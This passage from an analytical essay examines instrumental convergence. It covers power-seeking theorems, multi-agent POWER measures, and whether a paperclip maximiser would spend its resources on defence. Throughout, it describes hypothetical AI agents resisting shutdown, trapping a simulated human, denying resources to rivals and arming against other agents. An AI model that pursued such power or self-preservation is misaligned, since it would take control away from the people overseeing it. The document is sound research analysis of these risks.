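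One reply is that a much more capable agent would find power easier to get. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He expects agents to seek power because it helps them pursue their objectives, but says that whether they do depends on their abilities, objectives and circumstances. So he regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about many planning systems, with possible exceptions.

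Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume that power would cost a superintelligence little is already to assume something about its desires. This is a fair answer if we know nothing about the agent's goal. It is much weaker for a paperclip maximiser, which cares about time, effort and danger only if they affect the number of paperclips.

To see what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires, Gallow imagines drawing them at random, with no bias towards any outcome. In a single choice between two actions, such as seizing a planet or leaving it alone, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow also lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome. For example, an agent that likes calculating digits of pi might not want to take a break to seize resources, even if they would help it calculate more digits later.

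Gallow nevertheless finds a bias towards choices that lead to further choices. In one example, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. It will probably wait, because it is comparing today's prize with the best of all the later ones. The fork with the tunnel and the bridge has the same structure, so Gallow and Turner largely agree about keeping options open.

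Researchers disagree about whether keeping options open amounts to seeking power or survival. In Gallow's counterexample, an agent can choose certain safety, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because most of its possible plans begin that way. The example shows that keeping options open can conflict with staying alive, but the conflict arises because the safe choice leaves the agent with no further decisions.

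Survival usually keeps options open. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that an agent that survives could choose to do nothing, which would lead to roughly the same results as if it had died. It could also do many things a dead agent couldn't.

Tarsney also shows that power can be worth some risk. Suppose one situation lets an agent do better than the best it could do in another, whatever its goal. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to get into the better situation. This partly answers Gallow's objection, but it leaves open how much risk the agent would accept.

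Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a country can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because it may care a little about their people. But a little concern protects the competitors only if it outweighs what the country would gain by destroying them, as with the garden in the previous section. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and the leading accounts don't support the dangerous version of the conclusion.

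### What the theorems leave out about real goals

Like Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes claims about what would help with a goal from claims about what agents will pursue. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. A tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't establish this, since it suggests at most that an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist attempts to stop it. An agent could also seek POWER in Turner's sense to be better able to help people or save whales.

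He tests the counting argument with a place called Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and that it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, we could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If instead we think a capable agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

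The better reply is to accept that the number of states is a poor guide and look at which differences matter to the agent. A paperclip maximiser would be indifferent between the states in Dreamland, because none of them contains more paperclips than another, but it would care a great deal about the states outside. It therefore again has a reason to avoid shutdown, but that reason comes from what we know about its goal and not from the counting argument.

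Thorstad also objects that agents act on the goals they have, not on rearrangements of them. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, if training is reasonably good at teaching values, an AI system's goals are not random. As evidence that language models understand instructions sensibly, he reports that GPT-4o, an older model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act.

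Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Carlsmith thinks training might produce systems that never consider plans for taking power. But he thinks this might be difficult, because such systems would have to consistently ignore these plans even if they understood the world well enough to see that the plans would work.

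Thorstad's objection is a strong one against using the theorems to forecast how often real AI systems will seek power, because how often they do depends on how people train them. It doesn't apply to the case of the paperclip maximiser, whose goal we already know.

### When options cannot be ranked

Even if an agent's goal is random, we can't always predict that it will choose the option that gives it more power. Tarsney describes an agent's situation by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither set contains the other and this result doesn't apply.

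Ideally, a score would rank every situation by power, so that agents with random goals were always more likely to choose the situation with the higher score. Tarsney proves that no such ranking exists unless we know more about how agents get their goals. The proof is easiest to follow with four possible outcomes. A shield would let the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. A lever would let it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each device to two agents, where a good outcome has a utility of 1 and a bad outcome 0.

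| Agent | With the shield | With the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one of the four outcomes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants the shield, because the shield lets it rule out the only outcome it dislikes, while the agent that is hard to please wants the lever. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which device gives more power in a sense that predicts what agents choose.

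An agent that wants 32 paperclips is satisfied with almost any future in which they survive. A paperclip maximiser is harder to satisfy if its best futures contain vastly more paperclips than the rest. If another agent were nearby, the 32-paperclip agent might put everything into defence, while the maximiser might risk expanding. So two agents that both want paperclips may have different instrumental goals once other agents are around.

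### Near-absolute power and rivals

An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty wouldn't have to choose between the shield and the lever. Tarsney calls this near-absolute power, and finds that it would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it would require them to sacrifice a great deal. He therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining such power. If even the most powerful agents have no prospect of coming close to it, we may learn relatively little about what they will do from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

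This exception matters because near-absolute power is close to what a singleton has. A rival weaker than the agent can take that power away if it can block enough of the agent's plans. The agent then has to choose between growth, defence and bargaining, each of which makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. To predict that choice, we need to know what the agent wants and what its rivals can do, not just that power is useful.

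Rivals don't always weaken an agent's reason to seek power. If one of several agents has a good chance of defeating the rest, it could still gain near-absolute power, which most goals favour over an uncertain balance of power. The agent also has to consider that a rival might gain that power first and leave it with almost no influence. Rivals are therefore most likely to weaken the convergent reason to seek power when no agent can expect to defeat the others.

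An agent can sometimes have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can get the pizza they want only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves it to future work to identify when seeking power also means disempowering others.

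Agents with opposed goals also have reasons to control things they can't use themselves. Carlsmith describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers learned to use a ramp to get past the hiders' defences. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. The ramp was of no obvious direct use to them, but taking it removed one of the seekers' options.

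## How a second agent changes what resources are worth

Two agents can compete for resources without having opposed goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser shares an iron deposit with an agent that wants to make as many nails as possible. Neither cares whether the other's products exist, but iron used for nails can't also be used for paperclips. The same conflict would arise if the second agent wanted to make iron bridges or statues.

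### Using, undoing and helping

A rival that uses the same resources can make speed more valuable. Suppose the deposit holds 100 tonnes and both agents dig at the same rate. On its own, a patient maximiser would get all 100 tonnes however slowly it dug, so a machine that doubled its speed would add nothing. If the nail-maker is digging too, the maximiser gets 50 tonnes without the machine and about 67 with it. But a detailed survey of the far end of the deposit may lose its value, because the nail-maker might dig there first.

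A rival can also undo what an agent has already done. The maximiser's finished paperclips are a convenient source of steel for the nail-maker, so the maximiser has a reason to use some of its iron for protection, as with the thief in the previous section.

But the nail-maker might also help. Suppose the maximiser can extract only 40 per cent of the iron in its ore, while the nail-maker has a furnace that extracts 90 per cent. If the nail-maker smelts the ore and keeps a third of the iron, the maximiser gets 60 per cent, so its ore is worth 50 per cent more than it would be without the nail-maker. The nail-maker could also use the furnace to melt down paperclips, so the maximiser may have to treat it as both a danger and a trading partner.

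### Taking resources to keep them from a rival

Like the hiders who locked away the ramp, an agent can gain by taking something it has no use for. If the nail-maker would use a spare tonne of iron to build a second digging machine, the maximiser would lose some of the remaining deposit, so it has a reason to take the tonne even if it can't smelt it. But it gains nothing by taking iron it can't use if the nail-maker would only make nails from it. Apart from any use the agent has for the resources, denying them to a rival benefits it only if the rival would use them in ways that leave the agent worse off overall, counting any help the rival would have given.

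Learning agents can discover that it is useful to keep resources from another agent, even if nobody rewards them for doing so. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of neural-network agents to collect apples in a small grid world. Each apple gave a reward of 1 and later grew back. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while but earned no reward. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or removals were long, and less often if apples were plentiful and removals were short.

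Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings, so it learned to fire without reasoning about the other's aims. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses a version of the same game, points out that attacks also waste time and reduce the agents' total reward.

Both agents in that game like apples equally. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) describes a variant in which one agent gets a reward of 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other gets the reverse. Suppose there are ten of each fruit. If each agent takes only its favourite, each gets 10. If both take whatever they can reach and end up with five of each, each gets 7.5. But an agent that takes one of the other's favourites gains 0.5, as long as walking to the fruit reduces its reward by less than that. Different tastes therefore reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because each agent can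 still use what the other prefers.

Political scientists have similarly debated whether states care about how much they gain or how much they gain compared with others. Kenneth Waltz, quoted on an Open University teaching page, thought that even large gains for both sides won't produce cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, linked this concern with relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier work had generally traced it to assumptions about what states want.

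Powell's approach suits a paperclip maximiser, which has no envy. Suppose a deal would bring it 10 tonnes of iron and the nail-maker 30. If the nail-maker can't attack, the maximiser accepts. But if the nail-maker could seize 0.6 tonnes by force for every tonne of advantage, its 20-tonne advantage would let it take 12 tonnes. The maximiser would lose more than the 10 tonnes it gained, so it refuses.

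Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains can impede cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. One likely reason is that two agents who make a deal both gain an advantage over everyone who stayed out of it, so refusing the deal can also leave an agent behind.

### POWER when everyone is choosing

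Turner's original POWER measure is the average, over many possible goals, of the best result an agent can reach from a given state. With a second agent present, the best result depends on what that agent does, which may in turn depend on what the first one does. The result may not be unique even if we assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy, because there may be several equilibria. For example, if two agents meet at a narrow door, either could go first while the other waits. Both arrangements are equilibria, and each agent prefers to go first, so neither has a single POWER value at the door.

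Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner dealt with this by fixing everyone's strategies in advance. In the games that Stavrianos and Turner (2021) studied in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, each agent draws a goal at random and then chooses an action at the same time as the others. An agent's POWER is the best it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if everyone else kept to their strategies:

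POWER(i, σ) = E[maxₐ f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here σ lists all the agents' strategies, and σ₋ᵢ lists all of them except agent i's. Agent i has goal t and takes action a, and f is the reward it can expect.

Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the agents' rewards always add up to the same total, c. In such a game the agents' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium. This is because POWER assumes an agent makes the best reply to what the others are doing, so it can't be lower than the reward the agent actually expects. Since those expected rewards add up to c, the POWERs can add up to c only if every agent is already making its best reply.

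In rock-paper-scissors, for example, c is 0 if a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If both players always choose rock, each could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose each move with equal probability, neither can expect to do better than 0, so the total is 0. Stavrianos and Turner infer that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities, until one agent can gain it only at another's expense.

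In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER rises as everyone plays worse, even though bad play doesn't make the players better off as a group. Turner replied that this reflects something real, because better play leaves others less to exploit. The ability to win if another agent blunders is still power over that agent, but it poorly predicts how well the agents will do.

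Constant-sum games capture little beyond competition over a fixed stock of resources. The maximiser and the nail-maker may both end up with less iron than they started with if they can melt down each other's products, or with more if they can trade. Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that gaining POWER tends to come at others' expense outside constant-sum games as well. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes a measure of how far agents' goals agree, but leaves open how this measure relates to the scarcity of POWER.

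### An agent that learns second

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo looked at goals that are neither shared nor opposed. They ran experiments with two simulated agents, which they call a human and an AI, and described them in a series of posts that ended with *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022). To avoid having to choose between equilibria, they made the agents learn in turn:

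1. They draw a goal for each agent.
2. The human learns the best policy for its goal while the AI moves at random.
3. They freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own goal against it.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average how well each agent does from each state.

This order represents an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still.

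Harris and Suo define the human's POWER with the single-agent formula, but replace the best achievable value with the value of the policy the human learned before the AI began to optimise. This measures how well that policy works after the AI has adapted the world to its own goal. The AI's POWER has the same form, except that its policy is the best response to the human's.

The smallest experiment uses a three-by-three grid. The two agents can occupy the same cell, so there are 81 joint states. If the agents always have the same goal, they receive the same rewards at the same time, and their POWER is identical in every state. The human then benefits from the AI's options, and has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when the positions are reversed (0.914).

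If the human's and the AI's goals are independent, the human prefers the AI to have fewer options. The human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI also prefers to be in the centre, but the human's position makes almost no difference to it, apparently because the AI can exploit the human's fixed policy so well. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, so states that are useful to one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", since it occurs even though the agents' final goals are unrelated.

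Agents on this grid can't block each other or use anything up. They affect each other only because Harris and Suo draw a separate reward for every pair of positions, so when the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The experiment is therefore informative about agents that already have a stake in what the other does. The maximiser and the nail-maker have such a stake because they depend on the same iron. If they had separate deposits and no way to reach each other, they would have no reason to conflict.

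Harris and Suo also tested goals that partly agree. With probability β they gave the agents identical goals, and otherwise independent ones, so β is also the correlation between their rewards. Each state's POWER is then a weighted average:

POWER(β) = β × POWER(identical) + (1 − β) × POWER(independent).

The correlation between the agents' POWER reaches zero when β is about 0.2, which describes an AI with a 20% chance of sharing the human's goal completely and an 80% chance of having an unrelated one. The threshold might be different for an AI that was certain to care a little about what the human wanted, and Harris and Suo say that the curve depends strongly on how they mix the goals. They also say that correlation is a poor measure of agreement in practice. Two agents could agree about most states even if the AI's favourite state was among the worst for the human.

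### Agents that can block each other

In the last post in the series, the agents are in a maze with 31 open cells and have independent goals. If they can share a cell, there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Harris and Suo then forbid sharing, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 states and lets each agent obstruct the other. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
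|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The short-sighted agents' interests are slightly more aligned when the agents can block each other. Each loses an immediate option when the other stands next to it, so both prefer to keep their distance. In one position, for example, the human's POWER falls from 0.680 to 0.640 when the AI is in the neighbouring corridor cell, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 when the AI is at a junction further away.

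Agents become more opposed as they become more far-sighted. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI has the most POWER when the human is inside and the AI is close enough to trap it there, while the human has much less POWER in the same states. Harris and Suo saw this effect appear fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor above 0.9. A trap may take several steps to set and bring benefits only slowly, so an impatient agent has little reason to value it.

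The findings are presented as existence proofs based on a few examples, not as a systematic study. All the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whereas real rewards are often sparse, with a few far larger than the rest. The results also depend fairly strongly on how the AI moves while the human is learning.

### When neither agent dominates

The most restrictive assumption is that one agent dominates. The AI knows the human's entire policy, while the human learned that policy without considering that the AI might exist. Harris acknowledged that this would be a very distorted model of a chess game between players of similar strength.

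In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents that each control a motorised pendulum, with an elastic tendon joining the tips. Each agent tries to maximise its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence its own future. The researchers varied the relative strength of the motors. When one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down. When the motors are of similar strength, both pendulums can end up upright, although each agent usually has less empowerment than a dominant one would.

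Shah and colleagues made control the agents' only aim, so their simulation can't show whether agents with other goals would seek it. But it suggests that Harris and Suo's results may depend on the AI's advantage. Two agents that both want control may settle into an arrangement that gives each a good deal of it if neither can dominate the other.

A strong agent can also reduce another's options without intending to. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. The bystander counts as disempowered if it ends up with less influence over its future than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. This happened in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how Yang and colleagues defined its objective.

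Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant trained to infer the user's goal and help with it disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts, while one trained to maximise the user's empowerment did so in 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal, whereas the second already allowed for those movements in its calculations. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never let it out, because the user had no reason to go there.

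Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested it in 106 layouts where the version that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved less.

### When agents can't read each other's goals

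A reader of Harris and Suo's posts asked whether two agents with exactly the same goal might still turn against each other. Suppose both want to build the same house, but neither fully understands how the other works. Each might gather resources to protect itself in case the other builds the house badly, and the two might eventually fight over those resources. Harris replied that they couldn't answer this with their model, because it doesn't deal with imperfect information.

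Whether two agents with the same goal defend their resources against each other can depend on how likely each thinks it is that the other has a different goal. Suppose two neighbours each have 100 tonnes of iron and want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them. If they knew this about each other, neither would mind losing iron to the other. But suppose each thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its neighbour is a nail-maker that would seize all its iron if it had no defences. Defences that would prevent this use up 10 tonnes, which is more than the expected loss of 8 tonnes without them, so neither agent builds any. If the chance were above 10 per cent, both would.

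Now suppose one of them sees the other building defences anyway. A nail-maker would certainly build them, and another paperclip maximiser would build them half the time, because it too may be unsure of its neighbour's goal. The probability that the neighbour is a nail-maker rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5), or about 15 per cent, so the first agent builds defences too. Together the two agents have used 20 tonnes of iron to protect themselves from each other, even though they have the same goal.

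Political scientists call a similar problem between states the security dilemma. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) describes its standard form, in which states content with their own territory come into conflict because they aren't sure whether others want more. Two agents with the same goal would both gain from removing this doubt. But a nail-maker would gain from pretending to want paperclips, so each agent would need evidence that a nail-maker couldn't fake.

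Agents with different goals might arm even if they know each other's goals perfectly. In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The more a state arms to deter attack, the less valuable peace is to it and the harder it is to deter, so its neighbour has to arm more as well. A maximiser that has to put 30 of every 100 tonnes of iron into defence has only 70 left for paperclips. If winning a war would let it stop using iron for defence, it has more reason to start one than it would if peace required no defence.

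## Whether threats would stop a maximiser from making paperclips

A maximiser that puts 30 of every 100 tonnes of iron into defence still makes paperclips from the other 70. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argues that a truly intelligent maximiser would put all 100 into defence. The contributor appears as DL in *Alignment is not intelligent*, a post built around a conversation with the AI model Claude about the orthogonality thesis.

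### The argument for endless preparation

If something destroys the maximiser, it can't make any more paperclips, so DL reasons that it should put its own survival first. Comets, hostile aliens and dangers nobody has imagined could all destroy it, and any energy it uses to make paperclips can't be used to protect itself. It should therefore deal with every threat before it makes its first paperclip. But it can never be sure it has found every threat, so DL concludes that it will probably use everything it has on safety and never make a paperclip.

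*AGI is impossible to control*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that an advanced AI doesn't know what it doesn't know, that there might be threats it doesn't know about, and that it must therefore find and eliminate threats. Kristijonas Cyras commented that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises but does agree with the instrumental convergence thesis, since a robot can't bring you coffee if it no longer works.

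Both halves of that comment seem right. The possibility of unknown threats gives almost any agent some reason to look for them, but that reason may be weaker than its reasons to do other things. People can't do anything without food, for example, but they don't spend the whole day eating.

A LessWrong user called Gerardus Mercator answered DL by scoring the plan with the maximiser's own measure. Let N(t) be the number of paperclips that exist at time t. The score of a plan S is then

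u(S) = ∫ E[N(t) | S] dt,

which adds up the expected number of paperclips over all future time. If the maximiser spends all its effort on protecting itself, N(t) is always 0 and so is the score. Suppose it instead makes one paperclip as quickly as possible and spends the rest of its existence protecting itself. If it has a 99 per cent chance of making the paperclip, and the paperclip then lasts 50 years on average, the score is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 paperclip-years. Making the paperclip probably shortens the maximiser's expected life a little, but the length of its life doesn't appear in the formula.

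The reply refutes the claim that a maximiser would never make a paperclip, but leaves open how many it would make. An agent that made one paperclip and then prepared for ever would look much like the one DL describes. Mercator expects the maximiser to seek power, perhaps as hard as it can for a while, and to turn to its goal once it feels safe enough. How much safety is enough depends on how further safety would affect the number of paperclips.

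### Goals the agent might not know about

DL has since said that the paperclip example wasn't the critical part of the argument. *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof* leaves it out and starts from an agent's ignorance of its own goals. In this argument, an intelligent agent eventually realises that it might care about something without knowing it. It then searches endlessly for that thing, and DL regards this search as much the same as seeking power. The goal its designers gave it becomes irrelevant, much as intelligence can override an instinct.

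If DL were right about this, Mercator's formula would be the wrong way to score the maximiser's plans. One commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* replied with the example of a maximiser that learns it will irreversibly turn into a stamp maximiser tomorrow. It would make as many paperclips as it could before midnight instead of stocking up on paper and printers, and then probably destroy itself so that its successor couldn't turn the paperclips into stamps. So a maximiser that expects its goal to change has a reason to make paperclips sooner.

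DL proposed a test in which an agent wants cups, but its goal will change to paperclips on New Year's Eve. Its only possible action is to start a paperclip factory, which takes six hours to begin production. DL reports that ChatGPT and Gemini would have started the factory at 18:00 on 31 December and that Claude would have waited until midnight. The commenter answered that the agent wouldn't care, because every starting time gives the same number of cups. An agent that chose 18:00 to do well by its next goal would be maximising whatever was stored under the name "utility" at the time, which is a different goal from making cups.

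The commenter's answer is better. DL also gives the example of a traveller who accepts free checked baggage in case it proves useful. That is sensible, but the traveller already wants a comfortable trip, and the baggage is free. A paperclip maximiser can likewise be unsure which methods will produce the most paperclips, and has a reason to find out. But that uncertainty gives it no reason to care about stamps, and it would have to make fewer paperclips to prepare for every goal it might have had.

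Even if every intelligent agent did seek power, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. A reply to *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof* points out that the thesis is about which goals an agent can have, whereas DL's claim is about how agents with those goals behave.

DL's reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because so much is at stake if God exists. A vast loss from an unknown threat might seem to justify any precaution, however unlikely the threat. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, discuss a similar case, in which a tiny probability of a huge reward seems to give you a reason to hand a stranger your money. They propose that you can discount the stranger's offer if many other possibilities are symmetric with it. They model this on the old objection to Pascal that there are many possible gods,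 who might reward different things.

The same reply applies to some unknown threats. Perhaps aliens will destroy any agent that makes paperclips, but perhaps they will destroy any agent that builds a large fleet. Without evidence for either possibility, the maximiser has no reason to base its plans on one rather than the other. Backups, spare energy and better telescopes are different, because they would help against many dangers and provoke few enemies. The possibility of unknown threats is therefore a good reason for some general preparation, though the maximiser still has to decide how much.

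### How much effort goes into defence

Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", one more unit of resources should add the same expected utility in every use, including defence. Self-Aware Systems lists many ways for an agent to protect itself, including hardening its equipment, storing data in several places, guarding against intruders and learning to detect deception. The same principle applies when the agent divides resources between these protections and a paperclip factory.

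A simple model shows what this implies. The maximiser devotes a share d of its effort to defence and makes paperclips with the rest, at a rate of 1 − d. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that something destroys it. If h stays constant, the maximiser lasts 1/h years on average, so a hazard rate of 1 per cent gives it an expected life of 100 years. Suppose also that its paperclips count even if something later destroys the maximiser. Its expected output is then

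(1 − d) / h.

Defence reduces output by lowering 1 − d, but raises it by lowering h. Let h₀ be the hazard rate with no defence. If defence is weak, the hazard rate might be h₀/(1 + 9d), which falls to a tenth of h₀ when all effort goes into defence. If defence is strong, it might be h₀ × exp(−10d), which halves with about every 7 percentage points of effort spent on defence. The table gives expected output as a multiple of the maximiser's expected output with no defence.

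| Share of effort on defence | Output with weak defence | Output with strong defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| 44% | 2.8 | 47 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 810 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 199 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With weak defence, output is proportional to (1 − d)(1 + 9d), which is largest when d is 4/9, or about 44 per cent. At that point, moving another percentage point of effort from paperclips to defence would lower the rate of production by 1.8 per cent and lengthen the maximiser's expected life by 1.8 per cent, so output would not increase. With strong defence, the best share of effort to spend on defence is 90 per cent.

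An agent that puts all its effort into defence makes no paperclips in either case. If it already puts 99 per cent into defence, moving another half a percentage point would halve its production, so the extra defence would have to double its expected life to compensate. The closer it gets to 100 per cent, the harder it is for extra defence to make up for the lost production.

DL is closer to the truth if defence is extremely effective. If the hazard rate were h₀ × exp(−1000d), the best share of effort to spend on defence would be 99.9 per cent. There may even be no best share. Suppose the hazard rate is h₀ × (1 − d)², so that complete safety requires all the maximiser's effort. Output is then 10 times the undefended level if d is 90 per cent, 100 times if it is 99 per cent, and 1,000 times if it is 99.9 per cent, but zero if it is 100 per cent. The maximiser can always do better by shifting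 more effort from making paperclips to defence, as long as it still makes some.

That example assumes that enough effort would remove every danger. DL's argument depends on dangers the maximiser doesn't know about, but these are a reason for more defence only if defence works against them, and it may not work against many of them. If the maximiser also faces a hazard that no defence can reduce, a tenth as large as the one that strong defence can reduce, the best share for defence falls from 90 per cent to about 39 per cent. Once the maximiser has dealt with most of the danger it can influence, further defence hardly lengthens its life, so it does better to make paperclips while it can.

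Defence can also create dangers. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) gives an economic model in which a paperclip-making AI might refrain from developing greater capabilities for gaining power. Under some assumptions about how AI systems improve themselves, the AI would face the same control problem that people face with AI, and might lose the resources it wanted for paperclips. A system that it built to guard its factories could pose the same risk. In the weak-defence example, if the defences added a hazard proportional to d that reached a tenth of h₀ at full effort, the best share for defence would fall from 44 to about 35 per cent.

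### When rivals also choose how much to fight

The hazard rate in these examples doesn't depend on others' decisions, which is reasonable for comets but not for rivals. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas studied agents that divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. In a simple model of this kind, two agents start with 100 units of resources each. Each unit spent on production adds one unit of goods to a common pool, and each agent wins a share of the pool equal to its share of the total fighting effort.

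In equilibrium, each agent puts 50 units into fighting. That leaves a pool of 100 units, of which each wins 50, although each could have had 100 if neither had fought. Neither agent puts in more because it would lose more from shrinking the pool, which would be empty if both put everything into fighting, than it would gain from a larger share.

A weaker agent devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting. If one agent has 140 units and the other has 60, each still puts 50 into fighting, which is 36 per cent of the stronger agent's resources and 83 per cent of the weaker one's. The pool again holds 100 units and each agent wins 50. Hirshleifer called this tendency of the poor to catch up with the rich through conflict the "paradox of power".

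An agent that is weak enough can do best by spending everything on conflict and producing nothing, because it can take what others make. With 40 units against a rival's 160, it puts all 40 into fighting and wins about 49 units of goods that the rival produced. This still doesn't support DL's conclusion, because a maximiser would fight for the goods in order to turn them into paperclips.

### Building the defences first

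DL describes the maximiser making itself safe before it starts production, whereas in the earlier examples it divides its effort in the same way every year. The order matters if defences last. A wall built this year may still protect a factory in a thousand years, so it can make sense to put all the effort into walls at first.

Suppose the yearly hazard rate starts at 4 per cent, and after n years of building defences it is 4 per cent divided by n + 1. When the maximiser stops building, it puts all its effort into paperclips, and its defences stay as they are. If it never builds defences, it can expect 25 years of production. Each year of building adds another 25 years. The maximiser might not survive that year, but this risk reduces expected production by only about one year, because the hazard rate falls by the same factor as expected production grows.

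Another year of building is therefore always worthwhile, and the maximiser never has a reason to stop. This is the strongest case for DL's view. Endless building still isn't the best plan, because a maximiser that never stops building has no paperclips. There is no best time to stop, since stopping on any date is worse than stopping later but better than never stopping.

Even a small danger that the maximiser can't reduce can make it stop building and start making paperclips. If the total hazard rate can't fall below 0.1 per cent a year, it does best to build for 159 years and then switch. It has about a 70 per cent chance of surviving until then, after which the hazard rate is one in 800 a year. At the outset, it can expect about 557 years' worth of production from this plan, compared with 24 if it makes paperclips straight away. The lasting danger is why the maximiser starts making paperclips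 in this example, whereas DL treats such threats as the reason it never does.

A maximiser would start making paperclips when more preparation would no longer increase the number it expected to make, and it might still be in great danger at that point.

### Danger works like impatience

A hazard rate can make a patient agent behave like an impatient one. In the earlier example, an agent can bend a spool of wire into 1,000 paperclips now or turn it into a machine expected to make 1,500. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 builds the machine if the paperclips arrive in three steps, but not if they take five.

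Suppose the agent doesn't mind waiting, but there is a 10 per cent chance at every step that a rival will destroy the machine. The survival rate multiplies future rewards just as a discount factor does, so the machine is again worth 1,094 paperclips if it takes three steps and 886 if it takes five, and the agent makes the same choices as the impatient one. If the agent also has a discount factor of 0.9, the two effects multiply, and each step reduces the weight of a reward to 81 per cent of what it was.

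The comparison works only if finished paperclips are safe from the rival. If the rival would destroy them along with everything else, making them early gives the agent no protection.

### When waiting always looks better

A maximiser that can invest its resources has another reason to wait. Let R(T) be the resources it will have after T years if it survives. If it plans to turn everything into paperclips at T, its expected output is

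R(T) × exp(−hT),

where the second factor is its chance of surviving that long.

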